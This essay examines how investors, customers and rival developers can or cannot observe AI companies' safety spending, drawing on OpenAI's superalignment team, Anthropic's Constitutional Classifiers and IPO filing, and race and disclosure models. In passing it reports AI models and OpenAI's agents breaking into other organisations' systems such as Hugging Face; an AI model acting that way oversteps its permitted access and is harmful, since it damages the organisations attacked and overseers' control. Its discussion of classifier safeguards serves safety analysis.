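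In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other, and OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its roughly 25 members. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". On 21 May, Kahn reported that six people familiar with the team all said it had never received anything close to 20%.

These sources also said that OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and that the team's share was far below the pledge. Researchers could request extra chips between budget meetings, but, according to the sources, managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team published its experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips had held back its more ambitious ideas.

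Five sources thought the team's shortage of computing power had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, but another thought the team had been short from the start. The sources agreed that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its share.

People familiar with the team's work told Kahn that Sutskever had played no part in directing it after late November, although he was nominally its co-leader. During those months, the usual signs were still reassuring: the team had a public commitment, the chief scientist's name at its head and a new paper in December 2023. OpenAI's products could not have revealed the shortage either, because the research concerned systems that did not yet exist.

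The shortfall took more than ten months to become public, and employees had strong reasons to stay quiet. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the vested shares of former staff who criticised it. Altman said that he had not known of the provision, that OpenAI had never tried to enforce it and that the company was changing its paperwork. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares.

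OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Tech Brew relays a 2026 New Yorker report that the team received only around 1 to 2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware. OpenAI could argue that this fits the loosest reading of its pledge that Kahn's source described, in which most of the computing power would come in the fourth year. But OpenAI dissolved the team in its first year, and Leike's complaint and the six accounts make it hard to believe that the company was saving the computing power for later. A useful pledge would have specified a number of chip-hours each quarter, the type of chip and which teams' work counted.

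### Safeguards that run on every request

A safeguard that checks every request uses more computing power as the number of customers grows. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that an early version of the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model they protected. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic noted that this rise was not statistically significant.

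A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a version that needed 3.5% as much computing power as the previous classifiers. If the older system added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the new one adds about 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%. In a month of tests on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. In the paper's comparison of the two systems, the older design refused 0.073% of real requests. The earlier study's figure of 0.38% is not directly comparable, because the two studies measured different things.

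Most of the saving comes from a first check that uses very little computing power. The new system monitors every exchange with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces as it writes, and sends only the 5.5% or so that look suspicious to a separate classifier. An earlier design used a small classifier for the first check, which needed about a third as much computing power as the main one, and passed on 10% of exchanges. If running the main classifier on everything takes 1 unit of computing power, the earlier design takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The new one takes about 0.055 units, because the probe adds almost nothing. That is about an eighth as much, which matches the saving the team reports.

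The newer system uses less computing power and seems to protect at least as well as the older one. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. At the older rate they would have expected to find about four, so the result is encouraging but could be luck. Someone who tracked only computing power would have seen it fall by more than 96% and might have concluded that Anthropic was cutting back on safety.

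Users cannot see any of this spending. The developer can include it in the price, accept a smaller profit or, if it is short of chips, serve fewer requests. The same chips can handle 99% as many requests with an overhead of 1%, but only 81% as many (1/1.237) with an overhead of 23.7%, in which case customers may face slower answers or tighter usage limits.

Customers who notice a higher price or a slower service can't tell whether a classifier caused it. According to Epoch AI, the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in 2026 up to May, more than the older classifier's entire overhead. Customers would find it just as hard to notice if Anthropic switched the new system off, because the company's computing costs would fall by about 1% and the model would refuse about one fewer request in every 2,000.

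## Reading safety costs in company accounts and share prices

A company must publish its accounts before it sells shares to the public, which gives outsiders another place to look for safety spending. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. The filing contains the company's prospectus, which describes the business and its risks. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after the largest initial public offering on record. Investors can now study both the accounts and a daily share price, but neither directly shows the cost of safety.

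### Where safety sits in the accounts

Anthropic counts model development as research and development, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), and presumably counts safety research the same way. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, reported for Reuters that a September draft of the filing gave no figure for spending on safety research. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), an amendment on 2 November, before the listing, added third-quarter results and most of the other missing financial information, so an investor would need to check the final version for a safety figure.

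Outside the prospectus, Anthropic did publish one number in September, when it said, according to Wang and Soni, that safety work used about 6% of its research computing during one sample week in July. Converting that percentage into dollars requires total spending on research computing, a figure that MiniMax and Z.ai each disclosed for their own business when they listed. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) gives Anthropic's operating expenses for 2025 as $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing and cloud capacity. If half of that computing went to research, and the July week was typical of 2025, safety research used about $220 million of computing, or 1.7% of operating expenses. Halving the computing used for safety research would then have cut operating expenses by less than 1%.

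Staff transfers are just as hard to find in the accounts. In the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic lent about 150 product engineers to security and related work, it reported its first operating profit, $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion. If the transfer used 38 engineer-years at an assumed cost of $1 million each, the total was 0.3% of the quarter's revenue. Anthropic would have paid the engineers anyway, so the transfer added no expense, but the company gave up the features they would have built.

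Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The swing of about $1.5 billion is far larger than either of these estimates, so a reader could not tell from the quarterly results alone whether safety spending had doubled or disappeared.

A separate safety line would help investors, but Anthropic would have to decide what to put in it. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* describes the company's argument that it must build more powerful AI to make AI safer. On that view, much of the money spent on capability also counts as safety spending, so investors would learn much only from a figure that used the narrow definition.

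### Costs and benefits outside the accounts

Accounts record what a company spent but not the sales it missed. For Anthropic, the missed sales could be much larger than the spending, because its revenue depends on new models. According to the prospectus, as quoted by OnlyCFO, models released in the six months to 30 September brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains".

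A delay costs a company only part of the revenue from the late model, since many customers keep using the old one. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would have raised sales by 10%, a six-week delay would cost 6 × $1.3 billion × 10%, or about $780 million. This is several times the estimate for a year of safety research computing, and it would not appear in the accounts.

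Anthropic argues that safety also brings in sales. In the draft that Wang and Soni reviewed, it called trustworthy and secure AI a collective responsibility and said that "the market will reward it", but also that the returns on its safety investments were unclear. A company can expect a reward it has not yet measured, but investors have only the company's belief to go on. Records of why business customers chose or rejected Claude would be better evidence. A comment by Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research suggests a less flattering commercial case for safety. He told the Los Angeles Times that the immediate question about models misbehaving was whether the company could keep growing.

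In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading of the filing that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety, and that it would not slow development unless the whole industry did. If investors read it the same way, they would have expected safety to cost them little.

One penalty for caution is unusually easy to attribute because the customer, the US government, announced its reason. Anthropic refused to allow the government unrestricted lawful use of its models, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a district court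 largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

The lost government work is only part of the possible cost. Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that other customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Private investors were not put off for long, if at all. CNA's *Anthropic's path from AI startup to industry-defining IPO* (2026) reports that they valued the company at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May. The valuation might have been higher without the dispute, but any such effect is impossible to isolate because the company's sales also grew over those months.

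### Why the lower valuation can't be put down to safety

Expectations for Anthropic's listing fell shortly beforehand. 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026), a Bulgarian article that cites Reuters, says some current and prospective investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion in late October, down from about $2 trillion a week earlier. By then Amodei had called for slower AI development, several companies had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and the press had reported on the existential risks in the draft prospectus. Any of these may have contributed to the $500 billion fall, so it may not reflect the cost of caution alone.

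Part of the apparent fall depends on how people count the shares. On 10 November Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) valued the company at about $1.02 trillion at the top of that range and compared this with the earlier $2 trillion. But $1.02 trillion covers only the shares that would exist after the offering. International Business Times' *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range* put the fully diluted value, which adds staff options and stock awards, at about $1.4 trillion. The final offer price of $83 raised the fully diluted value to about $1.5 trillion.

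Anthropic's revenue growth was also slowing. Second-quarter revenue, at $11.6 billion, was about 147% higher than the first quarter's $4.7 billion, but the third quarter added only about 46% to that. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that news of the slowdown added to a wider fall in technology shares in October, when investors were worried that spending on AI was outpacing demand.

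A single valuation can't separate these causes. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* (2026) reports that the hoped-for $2 trillion valuation rested on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue for 2028, so investors would have paid about ten times that year's revenue. The valuation would fall to $1.5 trillion if investors expected revenue of about $146 billion and paid the same multiple, or if they kept the forecast but paid 7.7 times revenue, perhaps because other technology shares had become cheaper. Safety worries could contribute to either change, or to neither.

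Safety measures may have caused some of the slower growth, so the two explanations overlap. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weak quarter to its models being less attractive relative to rivals, and mentions complaints about how long it kept Fable customers' data, dislike of recent Opus models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Customers who left because of safeguards or data retention would show up as slower growth. Analysts would miss that part of the cost if they adjusted for the slowdown before looking for a safety effect, but they would overstate it if they blamed safety for the whole slowdown, because that would include customers who just preferred Astra.

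### What an event study would need

Economists often use an event study to measure how investors react to news. It compares a share's return with the return it would normally have had that day. If R is the share's return and M the market's, the abnormal return is R − (a + bM). The analyst estimates a and b from ordinary trading days before the event, usually over several months. If a is zero, b is 1.5 and the market rises by 1%, the share should rise by 1.5%, and any difference from that is abnormal.

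Anthropic provided an obvious candidate on 30 November, when Amodei published an essay saying that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The main aims were to improve the model's alignment and better protect its parameters from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

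The rise in Anthropic's share price does not show that investors rewarded the delay. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German market report, lists three other influences on the shares that day: speculation that November revenue had beaten expectations, reports of a coming Anthropic announcement about encryption, and the addition of the shares to MSCI's global indexes, which makes funds that track the indexes buy them. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* classed the delay itself as negative news. Another German report, *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), notes that the price had already been recovering and nobody can prove the essay caused the rise.

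The shares also had too short a history. Anthropic had been trading for six days, which gives five returns from one close to the next. They included a fall of 8.5% on 20 November and a rise of 11% on 27 November. The closing prices in *Anthropic Aktie*, a report on the first full week of trading, imply a standard deviation of at least 7.5%. A rise of 15.9% is therefore about two standard deviations, which isn't clearly unusual when the estimate is based on only five returns.

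Comparing Anthropic with similar companies would help only if the news had not affected them too. On the same day, shares in Palo Alto Networks rose 10.1%, Cloudflare 11.8% and CrowdStrike 8.3%. All three companies sell computer security, so their shares may have risen because of the encryption reports or Amodei's warnings. Subtracting their gains from Anthropic's could remove some of the effect the analyst wanted to measure.

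Even a perfect event study would measure only how investors reacted to news they had not expected. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that on the day of the listing Amodei had promised Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe. Investors who believed him had already allowed for some delays. The essay also combined the delay with proposals for a federal law that would slow every leading developer, so some investors may have bought shares because they expected rivals to face the same limits.

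The direct cost of the delay would be too small to detect in any case. The illustrative loss of $780 million is about 0.06% of Anthropic's market value before the announcement, and the shares moved by more than a hundred times that on an ordinary day. An event study could detect a much larger effect, such as a fall in the share price because investors decided that the company had permanently lost its position. To estimate the effect of a typical delay, researchers would need to average the returns over many delays at several listed developers, on days without other important news.

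When a developer is not publicly listed, its shareholders' stock prices are a poor substitute for its own. Amazon owns roughly 9% of Anthropic, a stake worth about $135 billion if Anthropic is valued at $1.5 trillion. If a pause cut Anthropic's value by 5%, Amazon's stake would lose $6.75 billion. That is about 0.3% of Amazon's value if Amazon is worth $2 trillion, and ordinary movements in its share price would hide a fall of that size.

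AI shares fell sharply after Amodei's first call for a slowdown in September, according to Dagens PS. Investors were reacting to the prospect of the whole industry slowing down, which would reduce demand for chips and data centres. The fall is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat one company that delayed a model on its own.

### Why hidden spending is easy to cut

If investors can see profit but not safety spending, managers have a reason to cut that spending even when the cut makes the company worth less. Jeremy Stein set out the general argument in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989). In his model, managers can raise this year's profit in ways that reduce later profit, such as neglecting maintenance, and investors can't see them doing it. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this would apply to safety.

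A developer has an underlying profit of $100 million. Cutting safety work by b million dollars raises this year's reported profit by the same amount but lowers the company's long-run value by b²/20 million dollars, net of the money saved. The company is therefore best off making no cut. Investors see only the reported profit. They treat underlying profit as a sign of future profits, so they value the company at four times their estimate of underlying profit.

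The manager gives today's share price a weight of 20%, perhaps because the company needs to issue more shares, and long-run value a weight of 80%. Cutting another $1 million raises today's valuation by $4 million, which counts as 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 to the manager. It also lowers long-run value by b/10 million dollars, which counts as 0.8 × b/10 = 0.08b. The manager keeps cutting until this gain and loss are equal, at b = 10.

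Investors understand the manager's incentives, so they expect a $10 million cut. When they see a profit of $110 million, they subtract the $10 million and value the company at 4 × 100 − 5 = $395 million, where the 5 is the long-run damage from the cut. Without the cut, the company would have been worth $400 million.

The manager still does better by cutting safety work. A developer that kept all its safety work would report a profit of $100 million, and investors would assume that it too had cut $10 million. They would estimate its underlying profit at $90 million and value it at 4 × 90 − 5 = $355 million. The manager's weighted result would be 0.2 × 355 + 0.8 × 400 = 391, compared with 395 after the cut.

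If investors could see how much safety work the company had done, they would adjust the profit figure for any cut, and the manager would gain nothing by cutting. Publishing only the amount spent would not be enough, because a manager could keep the safety budget at $50 million but spend more of it on work that also improves sales, and investors would see the same figure.

Investors in AI companies may care more about growth than profit. Anthropic made an operating loss of about $8 billion in 2025, yet its valuation rose several times over. Growth depends on new models, so the same reasoning applies to testing time. A company can release a model sooner by testing it less, and investors see the extra revenue but not the missing tests. A company that tests thoroughly therefore looks as if it is falling behind.

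Managers say they would make cuts of this kind. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). To meet an earnings target, 80% said they would reduce discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even if that sacrificed a little value. Only 8% would change accounting assumptions. More generally, 78% would give up some economic value for smooth earnings.

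The executives were answering questions about hypothetical choices, none of them about safety, and their companies were unlike today's AI developers. Still, safety research closely resembles the spending they said they would cut first, because it is discretionary and its benefits come later. Anthropic now faces similar targets. Analysts already forecast its earnings, and its first quarterly report as a listed company is due around 24 February 2027.

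### How far founder control protects safety spending

Anthropic's founders can ignore shareholders much more freely than most executives can. The seven co-founders hold a special Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, so they would win even if every public shareholder voted against them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders who wanted Anthropic to cut its safety work therefore could not force it to do so by replacing the board.

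In the example above, this control could reduce the weight the manager gives to today's share price. If the weight fell from 20% to 5%, the cut would shrink from $10 million to about $2 million. It would reach zero only if the founders stopped caring about the price. Each owns more than 200 million ordinary shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026), so a $10 fall in the price costs each founder over $2 billion on paper. They can't sell most of those shares for up to a year, which should make them less concerned about the price in any one week.

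Anthropic also has enough money to keep operating for a while even if it disappoints investors. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing and a related private sale brought in about $105 billion more. Together, these sums are over three times the $69.8 billion it had agreed to pay for computing and other commitments in the following 12 months. But its total commitments were about $895 billion, and it will need rapid growth or new capital to meet them.

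The voting terms would not protect the founders from lost revenue if a safeguard drove away a major customer. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, report that five customers provided roughly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty sets no minimum safety budget, so a board could honour it with a large safety programme or argue that a smaller one was enough. Delaware law requires the company to state periodically how it has served the people it affects, but Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on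 AI’s risks to investors*, observes that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results.

The same control would also protect the founders if they decided to cut safety work, since public shareholders who objected could not outvote them. The trust could use its board majority, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. Employees could support or oppose the cuts, since they own shares but many joined because of the company's stance on safety.

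The November delay suggests that Anthropic's leaders are willing to accept a visible cost soon after going public. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reported that they also moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, with over 100 more to follow. But the shares rose that day and reached a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. The founders have therefore not yet had to defend a delay while the price was falling.

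## What rivals can learn, and how safety effort could be verified

Rival developers can read Anthropic's accounts as easily as investors can, and they understand the technology better, so they can learn more about a competitor's safety costs. But they learn mostly about the costs that affect the finished product. Like investors, they can't see the staff time, testing and computing power behind that product unless someone with inside access reports on them.

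### What a rival can find out

A rival can test a product much more thoroughly than a customer can. Its staff can send thousands of prompts and compare the answers with those of their own models, with and without safeguards. They also know from their own work roughly how much capability a given kind of safety training removes, so they have a baseline that customers lack.

These tests reveal only the safeguards that act while the user waits. Anthropic (2026) describes plans, in its notes on its safety policy, for classifiers that review exchanges afterwards to avoid slowing the answers. A rival whose dangerous test prompt gets an answer can't tell whether a monitor flagged it an hour later. It may therefore underestimate a competitor's safeguards.

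Technical papers explain how a safeguard works and sometimes how little computing power it needs. After Anthropic published its improved Constitutional Classifiers, any competitor could try to screen its own requests with about 1% more computing power. Safety policies have spread too. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. But rivals can't tell from a paper how widely a company uses a method, or from a policy how many people work on carrying it out.

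A rival can also learn about a company's safety work by hiring its staff. A team leader such as Leike, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, knows how much computing power his own team received. Most recruits know less, and they may have promised to keep what they know confidential. The security controls that Anthropic planned in 2024 limit employees' access to sensitive information, including training techniques, according to their role. These controls protect against theft, but they also mean a departing engineer may have seen only a small part of the company's safety work.

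Outside reviews occasionally give rivals information they could not get from the product. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping to improve them. Rivals could learn from this estimate how fast Anthropic was moving, but not how careful it was being.

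### How knowing a rival's capability can raise the danger

In some models of technology races, teams take fewer precautions when they know how capable their rivals are. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

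A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Here e measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose first that there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2, and that neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both start at full safety, a team that cuts its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point, but it raises the chance that it wins and causes a disaster by the same amount. It gains nothing, so both teams stay at full safety.

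If each team knows only its own capability, its equilibrium safety level is half that capability. A team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75, and one with 1.2 chooses 0.6. The stronger team wins, with a 25% chance of disaster. Strong teams can be more careful because they will probably win anyway, while weak teams have to take more risk to have a chance of winning.

If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger one knows it is only 0.3 ahead. It cuts its safety level to 0.3, giving it a score of 1.2, which the weaker team can't beat even with no precautions. The chance of disaster rises to 70%.

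Knowing the gap can also make a race safer. With capabilities of 1.8 and 0.6, the leader can see that it will win even at full safety, so the risk is zero. If it knew only its own capability, it would choose 0.9 and leave a 10% risk. Averaging over all possible capabilities, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
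|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A larger µ means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners. Raising it from 2 to 4 cuts the risk by three quarters when teams know only their own capability, because danger in that case requires both teams to be weak. When everyone knows everything, the risk falls by less than half, because danger requires only that the teams be close. Open information is safer than private information only in the last row, where enmity is low and skill matters little.

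All of this concerns information about capability. The teams in the model never observe each other's precautions, and being able to check them could make the race safer. If the capabilities are again 1.5 and 1.2, but enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 when both capabilities are known. The expected payoffs are then 0.6 for the leader and 0.3 for its rival. If both teams took full precautions, the leader would still win, and the payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5.

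Both would prefer that outcome, but the weaker team could secretly cut its safety level to just under 0.7, overtake the leader and expect almost 0.7 instead of 0.5. The leader can rely on an agreement only if it can check its rival's precautions in time to respond. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest agreements as a way out of the equilibrium, but warn that secrecy about capabilities can undermine the trust those agreements need.

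An agreement of this kind does not benefit the weaker team at e = 1, because that team gets zero whether the leader succeeds or a disaster occurs. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a similar trap, in which fear of coming second makes players deploy early no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. Verification can help only developers who would rather lose to a careful rival than risk a disaster.

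### When openness about capability helps

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A team 0.3 ahead wins 57% of the time at m = 1, 86% at m = 6 and almost always at m = 20.

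Races usually become more dangerous as m rises, because cutting corners is then more likely to bring victory. The effect of open information also depends on m. States that know they are far apart have less reason to compete, but those that know they are close are tempted to drop their precautions. This temptation is weaker when m is low and luck plays a large part. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity of 0.9, open information is safer than private information below m = 6 and riskier above it. As in the earlier model, a race in which nobody knows any capability is never riskier than one in which each side knows its own.

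They illustrate this with two races of the 1950s. The Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite publicly in October 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, hurried to launch its own within four months. Soviet leaders also exaggerated how many long-range missiles they had. American planners, believing they were far behind, built quickly, and by 1961 the United States had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The missile race shows how an unverified boast can make a rival speed up. Neither case tests the model well, because nobody measured how far either country had cut its precautions.

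Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each bears the full loss of speed from its own caution but controls only part of the risk. This version fits AI developers better, since a test can cause harm before anyone wins the race, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one.

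Models also differ on how a wide gap between competitors affects risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger known lead makes the leader more careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which studies when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe, finds that a moderately hostile or weak competitor holds back until it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise that work as showing that a wider gap raises the risk when hostility is high.

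Leading AI developers know they are close together. Amodei said in November that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A race that developers know is close is dangerous if a small lead can decide it, but the lead on Epoch AI's index typically changes hands within about seven weeks, so no small lead has been decisive yet. That could change if the leader's AI speeds up its own development so much that rivals can't catch up.

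### Company rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety rules that take rivals' behaviour into account. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an April 2025 clause that lets the company adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

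To apply this rule, OpenAI would have to establish that a rival had released a model with a dangerous capability and without comparable safeguards. The release is public, and OpenAI can test the model for dangerous capabilities. The safeguards are harder to judge, because OpenAI's testers would see refusals but not monitoring that happens afterwards. OpenAI could therefore relax its requirements in response to a weakness that didn't exist. It has promised to announce any change, so the rival could correct the mistake if it were willing to describe its hidden safeguards.

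Anthropic's policy used to imply that it would pause if it could not keep its models' risks acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* (The Indian Express) reports that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic will maintain its existing safeguards whatever others do, but will adopt some stronger ones only if other companies do the same or it has a clear lead.

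The change was smaller than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, points out that earlier versions already allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was firmer. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The company concedes that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

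It is hard for a developer to tell whether it has a clear lead, because its rivals keep their newest models private. Suppose Anthropic's best internal model is four months ahead of a rival's best public model, and the rival has an unreleased model three months ahead of its public one. Anthropic would see a four-month lead, though its real lead would be one month.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's protections if it has strong evidence that they work better and it can adopt them at a comparable cost. The rival's published research might provide that evidence. Otherwise Anthropic would need to know how well the protections work and what they cost, and rivals usually keep both private.

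A separate set of commitments applies only when Anthropic can be confident that the other relevant developers are following its industry-wide recommendations. If it were 90% sure that each of five rivals was following them, and those probabilities were independent, it would be only 59% sure that all five were (0.9⁵).

These conditions make it easier to justify weak safeguards than strong ones. A competitor's release of a powerful model is public, and the rules let a developer respond by weakening its own safeguards. Evidence that a competitor is being careful is mostly private, so the conditions for strengthening safeguards may never be met, even if every company would be willing to strengthen its own if the others did.

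The new policy is also harder for rivals to check. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes it as replacing firm barriers with arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic, though he thinks admitting the change was better than silently breaking a promise. Rivals can see whether a company paused at a stated threshold, but they can't see whether its executives weighed the benefits and risks honestly.

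Both rules allow a company to be more careful than they require. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best, and in November it delayed its next model's training without claiming a clear lead.

### Why voluntary disclosure stalls

In theory, developers that do more safety work should reveal it, and the others should then have to reveal how much they do. Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, 1981) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*, 1981) showed how this works for sellers who know the quality of their goods. The argument depends on buyers being suspicious of sellers who disclose nothing.

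Suppose five developers devote 10%, 8%, 6%, 4% and 2% of their research computing to safety, and customers prefer those that devote more. If nobody discloses their share, customers assume each devotes the average, 6%. The developer at 10% publishes its figure to get the credit. The average of the remaining four is 5%, so those at 8% and 6% publish too. The last two now average 3%, so the developer at 4% also does better by publishing. Customers can then work out that the silent developer devotes the least.

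This reasoning assumes that publishing has no downside, but a developer may stay silent if it worries that its figures will help rivals. Suppose safety shares are spread evenly between 0 and 10%, and publishing is as bad for a developer as losing two percentage points of credit from customers. A developer with share t then gets a net t − 2 from publishing. If everyone below t stays silent, customers credit each of them with the group's average, t/2. The two are equal at t = 4, so developers below 4% stay silent and customers can't tell them apart.

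A more serious problem is that customers can't check the figures. Grossman and Milgrom assume that sellers can withhold information but can't get away with lying. Under their theory, Anthropic's statement that safety used about 6% of its research computing in one sample week should pressure its rivals to publish their own figures. But a rival that uses 2% could claim 10%, and outsiders couldn't disprove it.

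A company can make its safety spending look larger without lying by defining it broadly. If safety is 2% of its spending under a narrow definition and 11% under a broad one, it can report 11%. A competitor that reports 6% under the narrow definition will look less careful.

Developers also lack a common definition of the risks they are trying to reduce. California's law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's own policy reserves the term for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and the company covers legal definitions in separate documents. OpenAI likewise uses a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets Californian and European requirements, and it notes that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic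 risk differently. A company could therefore truthfully report a low catastrophic risk under its own policy but not under California's law.

Some published numbers are precise but hard to interpret. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had dealt with more than 18,000 internal security vulnerabilities. Without knowing how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many remained, a rival can't tell whether the figure reflects exceptional care or an unusually large number of problems.

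A target with a date and a defined comparison is more informative. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes the company's goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all participants in its public reward programme combined. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system with programmes it had run between April and September. An outside reviewer with access to both sets of results could check that claim, but the judgement published so far is Anthropic's own.

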